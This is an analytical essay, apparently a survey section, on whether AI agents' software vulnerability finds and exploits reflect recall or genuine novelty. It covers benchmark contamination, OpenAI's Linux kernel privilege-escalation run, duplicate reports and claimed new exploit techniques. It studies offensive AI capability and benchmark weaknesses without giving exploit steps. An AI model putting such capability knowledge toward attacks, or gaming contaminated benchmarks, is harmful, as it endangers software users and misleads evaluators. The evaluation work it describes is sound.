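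A date comparison also needs two groups of similar difficulty. In CTFusion, Lee and colleagues could not separate difficulty from contamination. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), in which agents reproduced known Linux kernel flaws without internet access, handles this better. Its cutoff was 30 September 2024, and the researchers checked that the older and newer groups contained similar flaws before comparing success rates. For example, race conditions, which depend on the timing of events and were especially hard for the agents, made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one. The researchers found that success did not depend noticeably on whether a flaw came before or after the cutoff.

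Often, too few flaws are newer than a recent model's training data to allow any comparison. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called KEX-bench, counts 16 combinations of agent, model and task that fell after the relevant cutoff, but they involved only three distinct vulnerabilities. A pooled rate would have counted the same three flaws repeatedly, treating what is closer to three observations as 16, so the paper reports the coverage but not a rate. More researchers should probably do the same in such cases.

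### Benchmarks that keep adding flaws

One remedy is to keep adding new tasks. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that turns newly published vulnerability records into working tests. They used it to assemble LiveCVEBench, which began with 190 repair tasks from 153 repositories and which they continue to update. The best agent in their experiments, running Claude Opus 4.5, repaired 42.3% of the vulnerabilities.

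Every model did worse on flaws published after its own release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one harness. This looks like the effect that did not show up in SEC-bench and CyberGym, and Luo and colleagues take it as a sign of possible contamination in existing benchmarks. But they split the tasks at each model's release date instead of its training cutoff. Models come out some time after their training data end, so some flaws in the "before" group were probably new to the models too.

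They also think the flaws were changing. During 2025, a growing share of published vulnerabilities concerned AI tools, and agents repaired 15.5% of those, compared with 25.8% of the others. Most of that difference came from the types of flaw involved.

In their logs, the agents seemed more familiar with the project when working on older flaws, which may be a further cause. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on average for flaws from before its release, and after 10.3 steps for later ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the code helped the models find the fault sooner, even if they had not memorised the patches. Memory of the target is different from memory of the answer or the technique, and it matters for the zero-day argument because a model has the same advantage when it looks for a zero-day in a famous old program.

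Adding new flaws to a benchmark helps rule out recall only if researchers report results on those flaws separately. The system behind SEC-bench Pro can also add vulnerabilities as maintainers disclose them, but the benchmark's current 344 tasks draw partly on security advisories going back to 2018. Lee, Liu and colleagues report a best score of 58%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. That is far above the 18% that the best agent scored on proofs of concept in the original SEC-bench a year earlier, even though the new targets are harder. But the 58% includes results on older flaws, so it doesn't measure success on unseen ones.

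### Contracts that nobody had robbed yet

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. They suit this kind of test because the blockchain records when each contract appeared and when someone stole from it. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research programme with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. In simulation, ten models together exploited 207 of them, or 51.1%.

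They then considered only thefts after the cutoff, which they set at June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 55.8%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier percentage, which pools ten models rather than three, but success clearly did not fall sharply when the answers were newer than the training data.

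Xiao and colleagues noted that some risk of contamination remained despite the cutoff, because people discuss smart-contract thefts in public. They therefore ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The agents found two previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in simulation.

These contracts went live between April and October 2025, after the March cutoff, so the training data should have contained neither the flaw nor the program. This is a stricter test than searching for zero-days in decades-old software, where the model may have read the program many times. Even so, both flaws were ordinary lapses. The developers had left a function unprotected in one contract and failed to validate a value in the other. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker independently exploited it. The attacker may already have known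 about the flaw when the agent found it. "No known vulnerability" can only mean that the people running the test knew of none.

The test also needed newer cases as models were trained on newer data. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) moved the cutoff to 1 January 2026, which left 12 new thefts to test on. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, given eight attempts at each, and no other Anthropic model tested did so. With only 12 tasks, a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

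### Flaws and tasks made for the test

Benchmark designers can create new flaws instead of waiting for them to appear. Galea Curmi and Wilde say ZeroDayBench scores agents on finding and repairing 22 novel critical vulnerabilities. Lee, Liu and colleagues, however, list it among benchmarks that use real, catalogued vulnerabilities and require manual construction. Both descriptions can be right if its designers adapted known flaws to new places, so that each answer was new but followed a known pattern. The benchmark's small size also makes its scores imprecise. An agent that solved half of the 22 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

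Rewriting an old task takes less work than finding one newer than the training data. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) took five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection for teaching security, and replaced the variable and function names with meaningless numbered ones. They gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small open models, and counted the mistakes that stopped each exploit from working. Some models succeeded on two of the original exercises. None succeeded on any rewritten one, although GPT-4o usually made only one or two mistakes.

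Jin and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have seen the exercises in training, or they may rely on meaningful names to understand code, as people do. One small model, Dolphin-Mistral, made the fewest mistakes on the originals and many more on the rewritten versions, which looks like recall. But five exercises are too few to show which explanation is right, and these models are now very old. When Johnson and colleagues changed the names in a different benchmark, GPT-5's score fell by only 0.03 points.

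A model can fail a rewritten task even if it never memorised the original. It can also pass by recalling the original solution, because renaming does not change the structure of the exercise.

KEX-bench changes the goal instead of the program. The agent must achieve a specific effect on a target that varies from run to run, so a published exploit written for a fixed target cannot supply the answer directly. Public material still helps. According to *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, agents succeeded in 7.5% of 495 attempts without a proof of concept for the flaw and in 22.8% with one. The design prevents an agent from copying a finished exploit, but not from following a published exploit's approach.

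*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of whether agents can filter out false alarms about vulnerabilities, tested for memorisation directly. It gave three models only the identifier of each test case and asked whether the code was vulnerable. Their accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than chance, so they had not memorised labels attached to those identifiers. A search of 15,636 logs also found no agent saying it had seen a case before, but this is weak evidence because a model may remember a case without mentioning it.

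### Which date counts?

A vulnerability has several dates, including when a programmer writes the faulty code, someone notices a problem, a maintainer commits a fix, an organisation reserves a CVE identifier, and the official record appears. The order can vary. KEX-bench uses the record's publication date. Lee, Zhang and colleagues use the identifier's reservation date, and the smart-contract tests use the date of the theft or the report.

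The differences matter because open-source development is public. A fix is usually visible as soon as a maintainer commits it, and the official record may follow weeks or months later. SEC-bench draws on public bug trackers such as GitHub Issues, where people may have discussed a flaw before anyone reserved an identifier for it. A flaw's official date can therefore fall after the cutoff even though its description, and even its fix, were already in the training data. To be safe, a tester would have to date each flaw by its earliest public trace.

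The model's training cutoff is just as uncertain. Developers continue to train a model after collecting the main body of text, and the later material may be newer than the stated cutoff. Some developers state no cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* could not classify any tasks for Kimi K2.5 because it found no first-hand statement of the model's cutoff. When a company updates a model, the new training data can also include tests that were absent from the earlier version's data. A result on "post-cutoff" flaws is therefore valid only for the version tested.

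Testing on material newer than the training data helps rule out recall only if the agent can't search the web during the test. Carlini and colleagues ran their agents in containers isolated from the internet, which the zero-day argument requires.

### New flaws, old lessons

Even if the flaw is new, the date is right and the agent works offline, the model still draws on what it has learned from older flaws. An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests how much this can help. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-32B, on records of Claude Opus 4.5 repairing about a thousand other vulnerabilities, and Qwen's score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. A version trained only on tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go repaired six flaws in C, while the original model had repaired none.

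Not all of what the model learned in training was security knowledge. The untrained model took about 16 steps per task and submitted its repairs without checking them, while the trained one took about 58 and ran tests. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) hypothesizes that knowing how a type of benchmark works can raise a model's score even on tasks it has never seen. The Qwen result fits that hypothesis. Training gave the model some mixture of technique, habit and familiarity with the format, which a split by date would not have revealed.

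Newly found flaws often resemble old ones closely enough for lessons from the old ones to apply. The agents in *CyberGym* found 34 zero-days, all of familiar types, such as reading past the end of a buffer or following a null pointer.

Carlini and colleagues call the techniques that Mythos Preview used well understood, and claim novelty only for the specific flaws and the ways the model chained them together. They add that most human experts don't invent techniques either. That is a fair defence of the model's ability, but testing on a flaw newer than the training data can rule out only recall of the answer, and the model may still have recalled the technique. To rule that out by date as well, researchers would need to establish when the technique was first described and test a model whose training data ended before then. Others have tried this outside security with models trained only on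 old texts.

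## What have models found in real software, and how much of it was already known?

In 2024, models found flaws in real software one at a time, and people could easily check each one against the public record. By the autumn of 2026, many people at once were reporting thousands of flaws that models had found, and two people often reported the same one.

### From single flaws to thousands

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent from its DeepMind laboratory and Project Zero security team, had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it the day they heard of it, before the flaw reached an official release. Google's researchers had shown the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems that remained. So the flaw was new, but the search started from work people had already done.

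In May 2025, Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described a zero-day that OpenAI's o3, a publicly available model, found in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Heelan, working alone, was testing o3 on a different flaw he had found by hand when the new one turned up among its answers. He considered the earlier flaw a good benchmark because attackers could reach the code remotely and spotting the mistake takes several separate observations.

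DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether automated systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. According to DARPA, maintainers found and patched one of the 18 in parallel. More duplicates of this kind came later.

Some of the flaws that models found in early 2026 had been in the software for more than 20 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports a conference talk by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had used the company's coding tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. He said he had never found one before and now had "a bunch". In April, Anthropic reported that the oldest flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview had been in OpenBSD, an operating system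 known for its security, for 27 years. A flaw that lasts that long in such closely read code had probably never been published, though someone may have kept a private record of it.

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two undocumented flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Google fixed the issue and gave it a CVE identifier, so outsiders can look it up. OpenAI also reported serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and an operating-system kernel, but did not name them at the time. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether those flaws had already been reported.

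By then, other people were also finding large numbers of flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. It also reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release had risen to nearly 2,000, after several years at about 500. The kernel's maintainers assign CVE identifiers to almost any fix that might matter for security, so this number is a better measure of how many fixes are being made than of how dangerous the flaws are.

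### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November 2026, describes the largest single search with published counts. OpenAI reports that its automated pipeline confirmed 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million. Such vulnerabilities let someone who already has limited access to a computer gain full control of it, called root access.

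Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) identifies the model that generated the 948 Linux root exploits as GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. The Russian open-source news site OpenNET instead names the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber in *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). That is probably a mistake, because Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) describes the model as still unreleased.

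The fullest set of counts comes from Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Sections of code chosen for inspection | 5,034 |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Demonstrations of an information leak | 291 |
| Working exploits for privilege escalation | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities behind those exploits | 948 |

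Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes a system in which scout agents picked out promising code, analyst agents flagged suspicious logic in it, triage agents tried to prove that the flaws were real, and exploit agents tried to turn them into working exploits. The scouts selected 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. The counts therefore describe the code that looked most promising and should not be extrapolated to the whole kernel.

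To reproduce a suspected flaw, the agents wrote a test program and ran it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with tools that detect memory errors. In 30 hours they reproduced 74.7% of the suspected flaws. Antipov says the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm the other 584, so some of those may also be real. This testing makes the count credible, because a model can easily describe a plausible flaw that doesn't exist, and a memory error detected in a running kernel is much stronger evidence than a description.

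The exploits also had to be checked separately, because in an earlier run 20 of 200 successful exploits had gained root through a flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI tightened the procedure after finding this. Such errors inflate a count of distinct flaws, because one easy flaw can be counted as several hard ones. At the earlier error rate, about 95 of the 948 would be suspect.

Removing repeats reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948 vulnerabilities, a cut of 19%. Radar Digital says that OpenAI looked at variants and the fixes they needed, which is sensible because two reports that need the same fix usually describe one mistake. In Antipov's account, this step came after the exploits, so the 1,724 reproduced flaws may still include variants of one another, and 948 is the better count of discoveries.

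The tests ran on a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections switched on. According to OpenNET, 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits worked in the harder, restricted environment of kernelCTF, a Google competition for kernel exploits. That is far fewer than 948, but contestants had demonstrated only 26 exploits in that competition in all of 2026.

People reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent them to the kernel's maintainers. OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and every patch. In the other accounts, the review is narrower: specialists check a flaw's cause, its exploit and the proposed fix before OpenAI reports it. The narrower version seems more likely, because checking 948 exploits and patches by hand within a few weeks would take a great deal of work. By the time of publication, OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious.

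The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits (what OpenAI would charge a customer for the same usage), or $1,280 for each distinct vulnerability. This covers every stage, including work on suspected flaws that came to nothing, but not the reviewers' time. OpenAI compared the cost with prizes for similar exploits at two competitions. At those rates, the 948 vulnerabilities would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million. The comparison makes the result look better than it is, because competitions pay for exploits that are scarce, and one of the two, Pwn2Own, pays less when the vendor already knew about the flaw.

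A better comparison is with OpenAI's own run in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,094 each. Bot Mutiny says the two models used the same research harness. The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws for 2.4 times the money, although kernel developers had spent the three months in between fixing flaws.

### How many of the 948 were already known?

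Removing repeats within the run still leaves any flaws that someone outside OpenAI had also found. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, notes that a third of the flaws were under public discussion. Antipov and Radar Digital put the number at 299 at the end of the ten days of running and analysis, when 61 vulnerabilities had fixes in the main kernel code and another 43 had patches in preparation.

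The 299 are 31.5% of the 948 but 17.3% of the 1,724 reproduced flaws, so "a third" must refer to the 948. If the three groups don't overlap, 403 of the 948, or 42.5%, had some public trace by the end.

It would be wrong to subtract those 403 and call the remainder the new flaws. The counts describe the end of the ten days, whereas novelty depends on what people knew when the agents found each flaw. OpenAI was sending in reports and patches, and kernel developers discuss most patches on public mailing lists, so OpenAI may have started some of those discussions itself. Radar Digital says the numbers *also* reflect independent work by the Linux community, which means that they mix other people's discoveries with the consequences of OpenAI's. The number that were new to the public record can therefore only be bracketed:

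| Assumption | New flaws | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 403 was public before the agents found it | 948 | $1,280 |
| Only the 299 under discussion were | 649 | $1,870 |
| All 403 were | 545 | $2,226 |

On the least favourable assumption, 57% of the flaws were absent from the public record, and each cost less than twice the advertised price. The true figures are probably between those in the top and bottom rows. Even the bottom row accounts only for public knowledge, so some of those 545 flaws may already have been in a private report to the maintainers, or known to someone who did not intend to report them.

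The system wrote patches for all 948 flaws, but only 61 of the flaws had a fix in the kernel at the end of the ten days. Leong therefore overstates the result in saying that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, as does Fadilpašić's title, which uses the word "patched".

For Firefox, the split between new and known is clearer. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. The model also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than people had thought. Known flaws make up 27% of these 111 results, but that isn't a rediscovery rate, because neither count would include known flaws that the model found again without adding anything new.

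Even if someone else had also found a flaw, the model may not have recalled it. If a developer first described a flaw on a mailing list in October, the description came too late for GPT-6 Astra's web data, which end in May, so GPT-6 Cyber very probably found the flaw itself. In Boden's terms, the flaw was new to the model but not to history.

Old public reports are more of a problem. The automated testing service syzbot has published reports of Linux kernel crashes since 2017, and some stay open for a long time. A model could have been trained on such a report and then appeared to discover the flaw in current code. To separate these cases from the harmless duplicates, a reviewer would need the date of each flaw's first public trace, as in a test that relies on a training cutoff.

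### How people discover that a flaw is a duplicate

No single list contains every known flaw. A flaw with no CVE record may already have been fixed in a newer version, which the project's version history may show. Mailing lists and bug trackers also contain reports that nobody has acted on, and sometimes a patch awaiting approval. Other reports are private, and only the maintainers can search them. One flaw found during the construction of SEC-bench Pro turned out to be a duplicate of a private report.

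It is also hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, because one mistake can crash a program in different places, and two accurate descriptions of it may have little in common. The best evidence comes later, when one patch resolves both reports. Researchers can group old reports by patch and then check by hand that the cause was the same, but they can't do this for unfixed flaws, which are the ones a finder wants to call new.

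This is slow work, and for now people do much of it. In *Patch the Planet*, an account of its programme for repairing open-source software, OpenAI says that engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before anyone contacts a maintainer. OpenAI acknowledges that frontier models produce many false positives, and says that the value of the manual review "cannot be understated", presumably meaning "overstated".

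Maintainers of busy projects now often receive duplicate bug reports. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who leads development of the networking program HAProxy and works on the Linux kernel's security list. Tarreau said the list received two or three reports a week two years earlier. In 2025 it received about ten a week, and the extra ones were worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten *a day*, most of them correct. He added that two people now reported the same bug every day, "something that never happened before".

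According to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF says roughly 30% of Linux security bug reports duplicate other reports. The similarity to OpenAI's 31.5% is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of the flaws OpenAI found that were under public discussion on a particular day.

### Why independent finders meet

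Duplicate reports would have become more common even if finders chose their targets at random, because the number of pairs that might describe the same flaw grows with the square of the number of reports. Ten times as many reports make about a hundred times as many pairs. Tarreau's observation that duplicates used to be unheard of and now come daily therefore doesn't, by itself, show that finders are choosing the same targets.

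Robinson's 30% is more informative. Suppose each of *r* reports describes a flaw drawn at random from a pool of *N*, all equally easy to find. The expected share of duplicates is then approximately 1 − (*N*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*N*)), which reaches 30% when *r* is about three quarters of *N*. At Tarreau's rate of five to ten a day, the kernel list receives about 1,800 to 3,650 reports a year, so the pool would contain only about 2,400 to 4,800 flaws.

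OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 flaws in a few days while reading 7% of the code. The random-search model implies that these were between a third and nearly three quarters of all the flaws that could be found. That is possible, since the agents chose the most promising code, but it is more likely that there are more flaws than the model implies and that finders keep searching among the same subset. Repairs also remove flaws, which should make chance duplicates even rarer. The calculation is rough, and Robinson's percentage is a spoken estimate, but I don't expect better data to support the assumption of random search.

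Some of the reasons people independently find the same flaw predate language models. One is that a published idea sets several people thinking about the same problem at once. Three teams independently found Meltdown, a serious flaw in computer processors that became public in January 2018, before language models could have helped them. Another is that code that handles data from strangers attracts many people, because a flaw there is worth more.

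Patches can also reveal flaws. Maintainers sometimes apply a "silent" patch, which fixes a flaw without mentioning that it concerned security. Techzine reports that the discoverer of a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag had to rush its disclosure because someone else had worked out what a silent patch was for. Anyone who reads new patches closely, with or without a model, can find the same flaw as someone else in the same week without the two having spoken.

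Language models probably strengthen this tendency. Many finders now use the same few models with similar instructions, and a new release gives all of them a similar new ability on the same day. Two reports from people using the same model are therefore less independent than they look. If both contain the same flaw, that is decent evidence that the flaw is real, but we learn little about how hard it was to find. The first person to report a flaw may also owe that as much to early access to a model as to anything they did with it.

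### Were any of the kinds of flaw new?

So far "new" has meant a single flaw that nobody had reported, and models have found a great many of these. Models and people both rarely find new classes of flaw. According to CSET, most security flaws discovered each year are variants or instances of known patterns, and researchers often look for these deliberately. CSET thinks this suits language models because they generalise well from patterns in their training data. On this view, the common complaint that models only reflect their training data matters less in security than elsewhere.

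The flaws that Big Sleep found in SQLite and o3 found in Linux were both memory errors of long-familiar types. Carlini described his finds in the kernel as heap buffer overflows, which are closely related to the "classic" buffer overflow in MITRE's catalogue. The people who reported the finds described here did not claim that any of them belonged to a new class.

The methods make such a claim unlikely. OpenAI's agents confirmed their suspects with tools that detect memory errors, and these tools report only the errors their designers had in mind. An unfamiliar kind of mistake might well have ended up among the 584 suspects that the run never confirmed, even if an agent had noticed it. According to CSET, automated testing tools also find only certain types of flaw, even when a model operates them, and are poor at finding flaws that appear only when several systems interact. The absence of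 new classes from these results is therefore weak evidence that models can't find them.

A new class of flaw may also take time to recognise. People tend to see a class only after they have collected several examples and worked out what the examples have in common, and somebody then has to name it and add it to the catalogue. A run that finds hundreds of flaws in ten days could include the first examples of a new class without anyone having noticed yet.

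Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google concluded AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to enable remote code execution, which means running one's own program on someone else's computer from a distance. This doesn't show that the flaws are of a new kind, since very old types of flaw can have the same effect.

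The difference may come from people's choices rather than from the models. A team with a limited budget will point a model at software that attackers can reach over a network, and it has more reason to write up a severe flaw than a trivial one. OpenAI's 948 flaws all require local access because that was the goal of its exploit agents. To separate the model's contribution from these choices, someone would have to give people and models the same code and goal, then compare what they found.

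OpenAI reports that its agents used at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques, which would go beyond finding new instances of old mistakes.

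## Have models devised exploit techniques that nobody had documented?

Models have probably devised undocumented exploit techniques in a handful of cases, although most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the models. A claim about techniques also needs different evidence from a claim about flaws. When a model finds a flaw, it has found a fact about the target, and dates can show whether anyone could have published that fact earlier. When a model builds an exploit, someone may have already given it the flaw and even the patch. The model then has to get from the flaw to an effect, such as control of the program, and there are often many ways to do that. Papers and competition write-ups describe some of them, and software makers have built defences against the best-known ones.

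Checking that an exploit works is easy, but it doesn't show whether the method is new. To determine that, someone has to read the exploit and compare it with published work. An old flaw can be a better test than a zero-day, because a specialist can compare the model's exploit with earlier exploits for the same flaw.

### OpenAI's ten techniques

OpenAI's claim about its Linux run is the broadest so far. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, "to the best of our knowledge", its agents discovered and used at least ten novel techniques. Four of the ten do preparatory work or make an exploit more reliable, five help gain higher privileges, and the summary lists the tenth separately.

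Most of the ten are new examples of kinds of technique that kernel specialists already recognise. They still count as new techniques if nobody had described them before and they can be reused on other flaws, but they aren't a new approach to exploitation. As with flaws in MITRE's hierarchy, whether a technique counts as new depends on how finely one classifies them.

The techniques evidently work, since OpenAI tested the exploits on a running system. It is less certain that they are new, because the stated basis for that claim is OpenAI's own knowledge. The human review doesn't settle this. According to The Hacker News, it covered the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity, none of which requires a search for prior art.

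Searching for forerunners would be difficult even for specialists, who would need to know more than the number and general kind of the techniques. But publishing a technique in full is riskier than publishing a patched flaw, because the technique may keep working on other flaws after one is patched, until someone builds a defence against it.

The ten techniques come from a run that produced working exploits for 948 flaws. Unless the agents used the ten very widely, most of those exploits relied on methods that OpenAI did not consider new. The qualifier "at least" is sensible, because finding every new technique would mean checking hundreds of exploits against the earlier literature.

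A technique that is new to the public record may still have been in the model's training data, which could have included records of earlier models' runs against Linux. I know of no evidence that this happened here, but a literature search could not detect it.

I suspect a thorough search would find precedents for some of the ten but not for others. The claim is plausible, but someone outside the company needs to assess it.

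### Forty-one known flaws

Outside researchers have measured the steps from flaw to exploit in more detail. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Lee works at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley works there and at the security company Bugcrowd. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short description and the patch, but no example input that triggers it. The model had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Each model tried each flaw three times, and Lee and Brumley counted a step if the model reached it in any of the three attempts.

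They graded 16 steps, from running the faulty code to running code of the agent's own choosing. V8's usual defences stayed on. For four of the models, the table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage when working in the same harness without coaching.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
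| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained limited powers inside the engine | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained powers beyond the engine's main barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached the top step on 18 flaws, while none of the eight public models reached it on any. In the preprint, GPT-5.5 reached it once when it worked in OpenAI's own harness, and Cheng and colleagues report that it is listed with two flaws on the benchmark's leaderboard. These results are from May 2026, and newer public models have since come out.

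The first row is weak evidence of ability, because the agent can see from the patch where the faulty code is. Some patches also include a test that triggers the flaw, which makes the second stage easier. The later stages are more informative, and the models differ most at the engine's main barrier. Mythos Preview got past it on 21 of the 35 flaws that had given it limited powers inside the engine. The other three models in the table got past it on a combined 2 of 41.

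That difference is evidence against the simplest form of the recall explanation, in which having published exploits in the training data is enough. All nine models presumably learned from much the same public web, including any published exploits for these flaws, so more than one should have reached the top. But one model may have memorized rare documents better than the others, or its developer may have trained it on more material about exploits. Half of Mythos Preview's 18 successes came from what Lee and Brumley call the historical group of flaws, for which published exploits seem more likely to exist.

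Later scores on the same benchmark will be harder to interpret. Lee and Brumley have released the test environments and suggest that developers could use them for reinforcement learning. A model trained that way may succeed by repeating what worked during training.

### What the random checks exclude

Lee and Brumley designed the grader so that an agent could not earn credit by pasting in an answer. The grader picks new random values and changes the memory layout for each of three rounds, and an exploit must pass all three to earn credit for any step beyond triggering the flaw. The exploit therefore has to work out the current values while it runs, because a value copied from an earlier run or a write-up will fail when the value changes.

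An audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions with such fixed values, and none earned credit for them. This shows that the check works, but 429 is not a count of attempts to copy published exploits. Lee and Brumley describe the values as leaked or guessed, and their typical example is an obvious placeholder number. Many of the submissions were probably rough drafts, since agents could submit as often as they liked.

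Lee and Brumley say they have not proved the absence of memorisation, only that their grading does not reward it. That is right for memorised values but too strong for memorised methods, because an agent can still earn full credit by following a published method, as in KEX-bench.

The prompt told the models that they had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore anything they thought they knew. Models can't reliably follow this instruction, or the similar one in CTFusion.

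Lee and Brumley concluded from the transcripts that agents were drawing on "technique-level recall", meaning that they used familiar patterns for each type of flaw and for building exploits, much as a human researcher would. In the more reliable runs, an agent read the patch, worked out which assumption in the code had failed, and built its exploit from there. Lee and Brumley did not see it reproduce a known exploit word for word.

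This supports the view that models mostly apply documented techniques to particular flaws. A transcript can't prove that a model recalled a technique, but recall is by far the most likely explanation for textbook methods. Lee and Brumley's description of the reliable runs also concerns the third stage in the table, which most of the models reached on some flaws, so it is weaker evidence about the highest stages.

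### The route that two experts had rejected

The most thoroughly reported candidate for an undocumented technique comes from the top of that ladder. Lee and Brumley report that, for one flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with the person who wrote the original exploit. The two had rejected the plan as too complex to carry out reliably.

Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, add that the publicly known exploits for this flaw worked only sometimes, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. They quote Lee as saying there was no publicly available information on "this specific exploit technique".

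This claim of novelty is stronger than most because Lee could compare published exploits with the model's, and they behaved differently. Lee had also thought about this flaw before and knew which alternatives people had considered. Lee has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. A private conversation between two researchers is also very unlikely to have reached the training data.

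Two people had already thought of the plan, so the case does not show that the model had an idea no person had had. In Boden's terms, the plan was probably new to the model but not to history, although apparently nobody had documented it publicly. Mythos Preview's contribution was to make the plan work reliably, which the experts had judged too hard.

This suggests one way models could produce undocumented techniques without being especially inventive. Experts often leave a route alone because it would take too long or seems too likely to fail. A run by Mythos Preview cost about $200 on average, so a model can try routes that a person would not spend weeks on. People don't document most of the routes they decide against, and there may be many of them.

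It is less clear whether the result is a reusable technique. Lee calls it a technique, while the paper calls it an exploit pathway. If it depends on the details of one flaw, it is closer to a new chain of known steps. Someone would have to try it on other flaws to find out.

Outsiders can't easily check this, because Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts of the public models but not those of Mythos Preview. Their preprint of 15 May cites an appendix on the case, but the reference is broken and that version does not include the appendix. Lee's statement about public information is based on expert knowledge of the field, not a search of the training data. This is also a single case, noticed because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

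The two accounts also differ on who ran the tests. According to the preprint, Anthropic supplied credits and had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This discrepancy affects the scores less than it affects whether we can tell if the model had help. Anyone with the exploit and the test environment can check the scores by running the grader again, but ruling out help depends on the transcripts being complete.

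"Technique-level recall" and the rejected route are compatible, because a model can use documented techniques in nearly every run and still occasionally combine them in a way that nobody has published. The Decoder reports that Lee, after reading the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one, compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. The comparison is favorable, but most fairly competent researchers do not invent techniques.

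Lee also reported that Mythos Preview reproduced a flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year. The dataset includes flaws with no public exploit or bug report, so a model has no finished answer to remember for these. But reproducing a flaw only means triggering it, so this case shows that the model could work out something people had not published, not that it used a new technique.

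### When defences block the familiar route

Leaving defences on can make a test more informative about novelty, because the model has to find a route that they don't block. If evaluators switch them off, techniques documented long ago may work again, and the model can succeed without devising anything new.

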